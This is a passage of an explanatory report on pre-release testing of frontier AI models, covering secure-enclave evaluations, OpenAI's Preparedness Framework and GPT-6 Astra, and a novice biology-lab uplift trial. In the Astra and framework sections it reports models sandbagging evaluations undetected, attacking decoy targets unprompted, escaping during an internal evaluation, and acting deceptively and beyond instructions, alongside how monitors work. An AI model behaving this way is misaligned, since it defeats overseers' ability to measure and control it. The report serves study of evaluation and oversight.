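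The most serious gap was in the code that ran Gemini. Rewriting it to use only functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary functions remained. AVERI could not inspect all of them or confine them to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this gap, and AVERI accepted it.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, states flatly that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. I think the technical report supports a weaker claim, that the set-up made the prompts much less likely to end up in a log or a training set by accident, which is how benchmarks ordinarily leak. Google could still have tried to read the prompts through its own verification service or through code that AVERI had not inspected. The participants report no sign that it did.

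Some of these roles are easy to separate. Trask and colleagues (2024) note that a third party can host the enclave and that anyone can run the verification service. A developer might object to third-party hosting because it would have to send its weights, though encrypted, to another company's machines.

Another option is to use chips from several manufacturers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), a Cambridge study, suggests running the same test on different types of enclave so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes results harder to fake. But each enclave receives a full copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any of them could expose both.

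Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on this kind of hardware from 2021, 2024 and 2025. Some require control of the host machine, which a cloud company has. When researchers find a weakness, the parties can reject machines that lack the fix, but that doesn't help with unreported weaknesses. For most test items, the remaining risk is probably smaller than the risk of sending them through an API. An institute with classified questions would need its own hardware specialists to judge whether the enclave is secure enough.

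As with multi-party computation, the evaluator has no guarantee that the tested weights are those of the released model, and Trask and colleagues do not describe any check for this.

Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by including a hash of the model's weights in the attestation, which the enclave publishes with the result. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which compares the hash of its weights with the published one and stops if they differ. The customer then knows that the answers come from the model the auditor tested, but every customer's request would have to go through an enclave. As a simpler first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would let people tell versions apart without learning anything about how they work.

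### What AVERI tested

The prompts in AVERI's test covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AILuminate measures whether a model gives unacceptable answers to such prompts, not whether it could usefully help an attacker.

A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it does well on AILuminate, and so does a model that knows nothing about nerve agents. If someone removes the safeguards, only the first is dangerous. A model could also do badly by giving instructions that would never work. Even a perfect score would have been little evidence about the most harmful thing Gemini could help a malicious user do.

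According to MINT Research, AVERI sent Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score. The pilot therefore gives outsiders evidence about a method of keeping secrets, but not about Gemini's safety.

The enclave would work just as well with the laboratory's 300 virus questions. It might make a developer more willing to supply a version of the model that never refuses, because the evaluator would not get a copy. But the developer could not see what the evaluator asked that version, so even after approving the code and limiting the number of questions, it would have to trust the evaluator not to use the session to collect real instructions for a weapon.

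AVERI's staff marked the answers themselves, which puts the test outside the International Network's definition of an automated evaluation. The enclave did not prevent AVERI from using a model to mark them. AVERI had the decrypted answers, so it could have run the model on its own machines without showing the answers to anyone else.

Automatic marking would be harder if the developer insisted that only a total score leave the enclave. The grader would then have to run inside, using memory that the tested model also needs, and the developer would have to approve its code. In the general design described in *Double Blind Evals*, the enclave returns only aggregate figures. AVERI had access to the answers, which made its test more informative than one that followed that design.

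MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment for its work. The institute refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that a common industry fund could pay for audits on a larger scale, or companies could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

### The cost of secrecy

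Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the H100, and did not measure it in the pilot. The TRUCE timings on the same type of chip give the figure some support for language models, since the enclave added only 1% to 3%, though on a much smaller scale.

Schnabl and colleagues did measure the cost of their own prototype, but they ran it on ordinary processors because their type of enclave could not include a graphics chip. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

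| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9 |

The enclave more than doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It slowed the model by about 10%, but the lack of a graphics processor slowed it far more. If each virus question needed a 500-token answer, this enclave would take almost 23 hours to produce them all, while the graphics processor would take about 12 minutes.

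According to the paper's summary, the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the run on ordinary processors without an enclave. By the paper's own prices, the run in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor.

The team also quantised the model, storing its weights with less precision so that it would fit into the enclave. This probably explains part of the 7.5-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the enclave and the graphics processor. In a dangerous-capability test, lower accuracy could make a model look safer than it is. An H100 enclave avoids the problem for models that fit on it at full precision.

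Trask and colleagues say, however, that the main bottleneck is not computing but the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code. They don't report how long this took for the Gemini pilot. In the formula for the time to a result, an enclave adds almost nothing to the running time but can add a lot to the time for agreement and set-up. The laboratory's developer had three weeks before release, and a code review started in the first week might not finish in time.

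Most of this work could happen earlier. The two sides could sign one agreement for several models and review the developer's code once, then only the changes. They could also agree on a standard interface between tests and models, which would make mock versions unnecessary for simple question sets. The authors hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. Participants in the 2024 trial had asked for something similar because the technical details overwhelmed them.

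Legislation may give developers a reason to do this work. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security and privacy but include little guidance on how to achieve them. A legal duty might shorten the argument over whether to allow a test, but someone would still have to review the code.

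### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on one H100, but the strongest models need more than one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so each connection between them needs encryption, and each chip needs its own attestation.

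Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. In their 2024 account, they warned that clusters bring a new kind of leak, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works even if nobody can read the messages. Schnabl and colleagues suggest testing a smaller version of a large model, with an attestation that it came from the original. The attestation does not show that the smaller version is as capable as the original.

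### Agents and further training

The double-blind method requires both sides to approve the code before it runs, but an agent writes new code as it works, which nobody can approve in advance. The two sides would instead have to approve a sandbox, a closed area of the machine that limits what any program inside it can do. Schnabl and colleagues already run the evaluator's code in one so that it can't tamper with the rest of the enclave. For an agent, the sandbox would also have to contain all the software and data the task requires. In a hacking test, this could mean several simulated computers for the agent to attack, because a connection to outside machines could leak the secret material.

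An enclave hides its contents from outsiders, but a hacking test also needs safeguards to stop the model from escaping, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the developer can't see the test, it can't watch for an escape. The evaluator would have to do all the monitoring, or the two sides could agree on an automatic alarm that alerts the developer to a problem without revealing the task.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation itself could protect against a misbehaving model. If the model changed its weights, its sandbox or the software that runs the test, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But they describe the enclave as measuring each layer of software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave has issued its report. To stop a misbehaving model, the enclave would need to repeat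 the measurements throughout the run and shut itself down when one of them changed.

Fine-tuning is also limited by memory. Running a model typically takes two bytes per parameter, but a common way of training all its weights takes about 16, because the computer also has to store the direction and recent history of each change. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes to run and 128 to train this way, so the training would not fit on the pilot's single H100. Methods that train only a small set of additional weights need much less memory.

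An evaluator could keep its training examples as secret as its test questions by fine-tuning the model inside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues used the preparation step in their design for quantisation, but note that it could also include fine-tuning. The enclave would attest that the fine-tuned model came from the developer's original, run the test on it and then delete it.

The developer would have to approve functions that read and change the model's weights or examine its internal activity, which is more access than a question-and-answer test requires. The developer could insist that only summary results leave the enclave, but an evaluator who finds something odd in a summary usually wants to see the details.

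## Fast tests first, slow studies if needed: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A secure enclave can keep a test secret, but the developer still has to decide how much testing each model needs. If every model had to wait for a laboratory study, releases would stop for months at a time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, puts every model within its scope through quick automated tests and adds slower studies only when OpenAI's own advisers want more evidence.

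OpenAI says it made the change because it now releases models more often. Advances in reasoning let it improve a model with less new training than before, and testing has to keep pace. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, describes a growing set of automated tests for this purpose, and expert-led studies to make sure that those tests measure the right things.

### Two kinds of threshold

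The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

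OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, to measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, because no program can check whether a model "gives novices meaningful help". For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for High or Critical capability in advance. One such threshold is 80% on the 60 laboratory questions. Whether GPT-5.4 passed it depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

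The framework avoids most of that problem by calling for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Testers should also use the model's strongest settings and the best available tools, to match what a capable attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should try fine-tuning the model as well.

The slower studies, called deep dives, can include red-teaming by experts, tests by outside organisations, and laboratory studies that compare people working with and without the model. OpenAI intends to use them to settle doubtful cases and to check from time to time that the automated tests still work.

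### From a score to a decision

A model covered by the framework goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs all the scalable evaluations before release.
2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to read them.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the report. It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or recommend a deep dive.
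4. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score above an indicative threshold doesn't automatically trigger anything. The group can ask for a deep dive on a model that scored low, or class a model as High without a deep dive.

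The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff will use them. A smaller model derived from one that OpenAI has found to be below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI can also reuse the safeguards it has built for one High model, so it mainly needs to check whether the next model has reached Critical.

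### Choosing the score that triggers a closer look

OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. For a given test, raising one tends to lower the other, because a lower indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a developer tests 20 models, 2 of them dangerous, and sends every flagged model to a deep dive. The developer can choose between two settings of the same test. The numbers below are averages.

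| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90% | 99% |
| Safe models cleared | 90% | 70% |
| Deep dives on dangerous models | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Deep dives on safe models | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Total deep dives | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 50% | 27% |

The stricter setting cuts misses by 90% but roughly doubles the number of deep dives. If each takes three weeks and one team does them all, the total time rises from about 11 weeks to 22. The developer runs about 21 additional deep dives for every additional dangerous model it catches. That may be worthwhile if a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, but the calculation assumes that deep dives never fail.

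If deep dives identify only 80% of the dangerous models they examine, the developer misses 0.56 dangerous models with the looser setting and 0.42 with the stricter one. Keeping the looser setting and improving the deep dives to 95% would work better than switching to the stricter setting, because the developer would then miss only 0.29.

### How a developer could learn the error rates

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A developer would have to learn them by comparing the results of quick tests with those of deep dives.

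Deep dives on flagged models reveal only false alarms, so to find misses the developer would also have to study models that passed. With the looser setting, an average of 16.4 of the 20 models pass, including an average of 0.2 dangerous ones, or about one in 82. A few deep dives on randomly chosen models from this group would almost certainly find no dangerous ones. Examining models that scored just below the threshold would make more sense, although this could miss a dangerous model that scored very low because of poor elicitation.

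Even a perfect record would at first be weak evidence that the quick test is reliable. Suppose slow studies identify ten dangerous models, and the quick test had flagged all ten. A test that catches only 74% of dangerous models would still flag all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The ten cases would probably be even weaker evidence than this, because a company's successive models resemble each other, so a test that catches one is likely to catch the next.

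### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

A developer can also treat a model as dangerous without waiting for proof. In July 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that there was no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose the classification as a precaution.

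In June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later took the same approach to hacking. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) wrote in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report, that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. Two months later, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

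If the safeguards are ready, applying them right away can take fewer resources than a long study, and a false alarm does less damage than a miss. But this can burden legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the model now refuses. A developer that skips the deep dive also never finds out whether its quick tests gave the right result for that model.

### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks from warning to release

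OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra took longer, because a Critical finding would affect the model's development as well as its release. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

OpenAI announced this the next day and took precautions before it had a final answer. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests.

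OpenAI gave its final answer on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest item. OpenAI also worried about contamination.

So the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws had all become public between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text while doing so. With only 20 items, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the set can reveal only large gaps between models.

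During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This was more relevant to the Critical threshold than the score was, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the benchmark covered known ones.

Experts then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system, both well defended. In the browser, it found new flaws and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

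The quick tests had shown signs of danger within days, and the slower work took about three and a half weeks. That is fast for an in-depth study, and it is possible because experts can find out at once whether a software attack works, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. In its tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through, so the company added filters and monitoring and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

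OpenAI also tested whether Astra might attack systems on its own initiative. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework called for halting development until it had, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and set the new requirements as it went. It therefore wrote much of the standard and judged Astra against it within the same few weeks.

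OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations ("sandbag") without being caught. This didn't affect the cybersecurity decision, since Astra had scored high. But if a later model has the same ability and scores low, the quick tests in the framework's first stage will give much less reason to skip a deep dive. The framework suggests finding an elicitation method that defeats sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

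### What changed after August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, citing Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so even a perfect check before release would have come too late to prevent it.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. That is a false negative, though it led to weak supervision inside the company rather than an unsafe release.

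OpenAI now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. The system has two stages, much like the framework. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and need more. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

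In late September OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

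OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on compliance with Californian and European law, and described the older document as the foundation of its approach. The company's *Safety* page lists new posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, including revised rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

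It is less clear who does the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disputes this and says the team remains.

### The dispute over testing time

In April 2025, the month OpenAI published the framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

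Both claims can be true. Automation makes existing tests faster to run and mark, but it does little to help a tester who notices something strange and wants to design a new experiment. The framework leaves that work to deep dives, so the shorter schedule is defensible only if OpenAI orders a deep dive whenever one is needed and waits for the result.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubts that it will. He writes that the company has rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a release. He would prefer a safety buffer to allow for capabilities that better elicitation might later reveal. If a score of 60% would indicate danger and better methods might add 15 points, the developer should act at 45%. He thinks such a buffer would make it less important to complete every test by release day.

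OpenAI accepts in the framework that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do. It promises to take the uncertainty into account but doesn't commit to a buffer of any particular size.

Stein-Perlman also objects that outside evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. An earlier version of the framework promised independent audits of the test results. He says OpenAI ignored that promise, and he calls the new wording weaker but more honest. He does not expect the advisory group or the board to overrule the company's leadership.

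The framework includes some checks. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations, the advisory group can seek opinions from independent experts, and OpenAI promises to publish its tests and its reasoning for major releases. But nobody outside the company can demand a deep dive. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links this clause to the commercial pressure to release models quickly.

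Events in 2026 count partly in OpenAI's favour. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and in late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the cancellation but says that having a successor ready less than a month after GPT-6 Astra was too fast. OpenAI's researchers had found the new model more deceptive about its actions and more likely to exceed its instructions. A test of dangerous capabilities could have missed these problems because they concern how the model behaves.

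### Two other ways to order the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a similar progression among its member companies, but with three stages. A developer first compares the new model with an earlier one, using benchmarks such as WMDP. It may run only part of a benchmark at first and complete it if the score approaches a level of concern. If the new model is consistently weaker than one already judged safe, the developer can stop after this stage.

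Otherwise, the developer looks for bottlenecks, the skills that an attacker would lack without the model. If the bottleneck for novices is practical laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a large part of the attack with safe materials and measures the model's uplift.

The first stage can clear most models that lag behind the frontier. It is much less useful for the strongest model yet, because that model is no weaker than its predecessors. The Forum also warns that a new skill, such as working with images, may need its own assessment even if the model's benchmark scores are unremarkable. It says developers often run the three kinds of assessment in parallel or go back and forth between them.

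METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. Such a company runs cheap benchmarks of general ability and dangerous knowledge, and sets its thresholds well below the scores of human experts and leading models, which provides the kind of buffer Stein-Perlman wants. For BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, the template lists two reference scores: 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for OpenAI's o1. The company then fills in a lower threshold.

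The template also leaves less to discretion. The company must begin the fuller evaluations if a model reaches any of the thresholds, or if the company has specially trained it on biological or chemical data. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangers the results rule out. The company repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one it evaluated this way. If it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development.

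OpenAI could not simply adopt METR's inexpensive first stage, because every new OpenAI flagship model would exceed such low thresholds and need the slow studies.

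## A slow study in full: the laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of them could ask AI models for help. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the study as a randomised controlled trial, assigning access to the models by chance so that the two groups should otherwise have been alike. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

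### People, tools and tasks

The team recruited in the Boston area and accepted only people with two weeks or less of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Before random assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

The 76 novices in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

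Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Safety officers supervised them, but nobody taught them techniques or gave them a protocol. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A firewall blocked email and chat, so they couldn't ask an expert.

All the materials were low-risk, and the tasks were separate exercises that together did not make a dangerous product. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease and can't copy itself on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

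| Task | What participants had to do | Internet only (%) | Internet and models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells growing over several generations | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Join pieces of DNA into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | Make the harmless virus in human cells | 12 | 18 |
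| RNA quantification | Measure the amount of RNA in a sample | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Before the trial began, the team registered its main endpoint as the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. People who dropped out counted as failures. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the scientists who judged them didn't know who had used a model. After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, but it didn't yet know which results belonged to which group.

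### What nine successes can show

Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. Two more successes with models would have given that group the higher success rate. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

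Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices can do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 can do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52.

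An improvement from 20 to 52 would matter a great deal, and the interval only just includes it. Anything much larger is unlikely, so the trial is fair evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. The result is also consistent with no benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is another reason for caution. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a smaller ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

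The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Among participants who attended at least 90% of the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the team tracked, more people with models than without reached the stage. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the fifth stage of a task has also passed the first four, so one able participant raises several of the counts.

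### What the written tests had suggested

Models of the same generation did very well on written tests. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the trial's team, reports that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in the experts' own specialties. Based on that result, one would have expected o3 to give a novice something close to expert help.

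Many people did expect a large effect. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict what share of the novices in each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only (%) | Internet and models (%) |
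|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8 | 16 |
| Median of all forecasts | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists made the least accurate estimates, although there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. They overestimated what novices could do even without AI. This matters for pre-deployment checks because developers ask such specialists to judge what a high benchmark score means in practice.

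Written tests may still be useful despite the trial's results, because they might rank models in the right order even if they exaggerate how much any of them helps a novice. The trial covered only one generation of models, so nobody can tell from it whether models with higher scores give more practical help.

### Where the help may have got lost

The need for skills that a person can't learn by reading may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But cell culture relies heavily on touch and on judging cells by eye, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Far more people failed at cloning, even though its first step is a problem about DNA sequences that a person can solve on a computer.

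The models often got that puzzle wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published in November 2026, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original records showed that 56 people in the model group had requested the right DNA pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate of the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original records implied.

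The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Bad advice may explain why the models gave no advantage. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But bad advice can't explain why cloning was hard in the first place, because the internet group did about as well without any AI advice.

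An expert might have noticed such errors or asked a better question. Specialists write benchmark questions with the right terms and the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter. The same article reports that novices with AI help scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but it suggests that much of a model's ability can go unused even when no laboratory work is involved.

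In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. (The figure leaves out Claude, whose logs did not record uploads.) Better training might help, but participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. That isn't strong evidence either way, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

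The laboratory trial is itself a proxy for a real attack, and it could overstate or understate the danger. Real attackers would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect all the steps, and Active Site notes that the stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. But attackers could also take longer than eight weeks, consult other people and build software around the model.

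They may also be more capable than the average participant. If success in cloning and success in virus production had been unrelated, about 2% (18% × 12%) of the internet group, or one or two people, would have managed both. Five did, which suggests that a few capable people accounted for many of the successes. An average over all novices could hide a large benefit to such capable people.

### The cost in time

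The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than any testing window that outside evaluators have described. It ended on 22 August 2025. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Preparation took longer still, occupying four people full time for more than a year as they designed and piloted the tasks, obtained ethical approval and recruited participants. The trial cost $1.9 million in total. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million, so money is not the main obstacle. METR considers skilled staff harder to find, and expects later trials to go faster now that a team has worked out how to run one.

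Randomised trials in medicine also lag behind model releases, typically by more than Active Site's did. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier.

### Calibrating a fast test

A slow trial can still be useful for later models if researchers can use it to interpret scores on a fast benchmark. To do that, they need to know how much practical success changes when the score changes. The 2025 trial can't provide this because it covers only one generation of models, and its participants switched freely between three companies' products, so the group's result can't be matched to a single benchmark score.

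A better design would give each group one model, choose models with clearly different benchmark scores and keep an internet-only group for comparison. For the groups with models, researchers could then fit an equation such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = skill − difficulty + b × score

where p is a person's chance of completing a task and b measures how much a higher benchmark score helps. If b is close to zero, the benchmark doesn't predict practical success. If a gain of 20 points doubles the odds, a task that 20% of novices complete with the weaker model should be within reach of 33% with the stronger one. Researchers could publish that prediction before the next trial and see whether it holds.

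METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted the core of this design in AI research rather than biology. It randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Laboratory trials are difficult because they need many participants. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take about 350 people in each group, and detecting a gap as large as the one in cell culture would take about 220, by the method Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial is set up, but each new group needs its own participants. Recording intermediate stages, as the 2025 trial did, would yield more information per participant.

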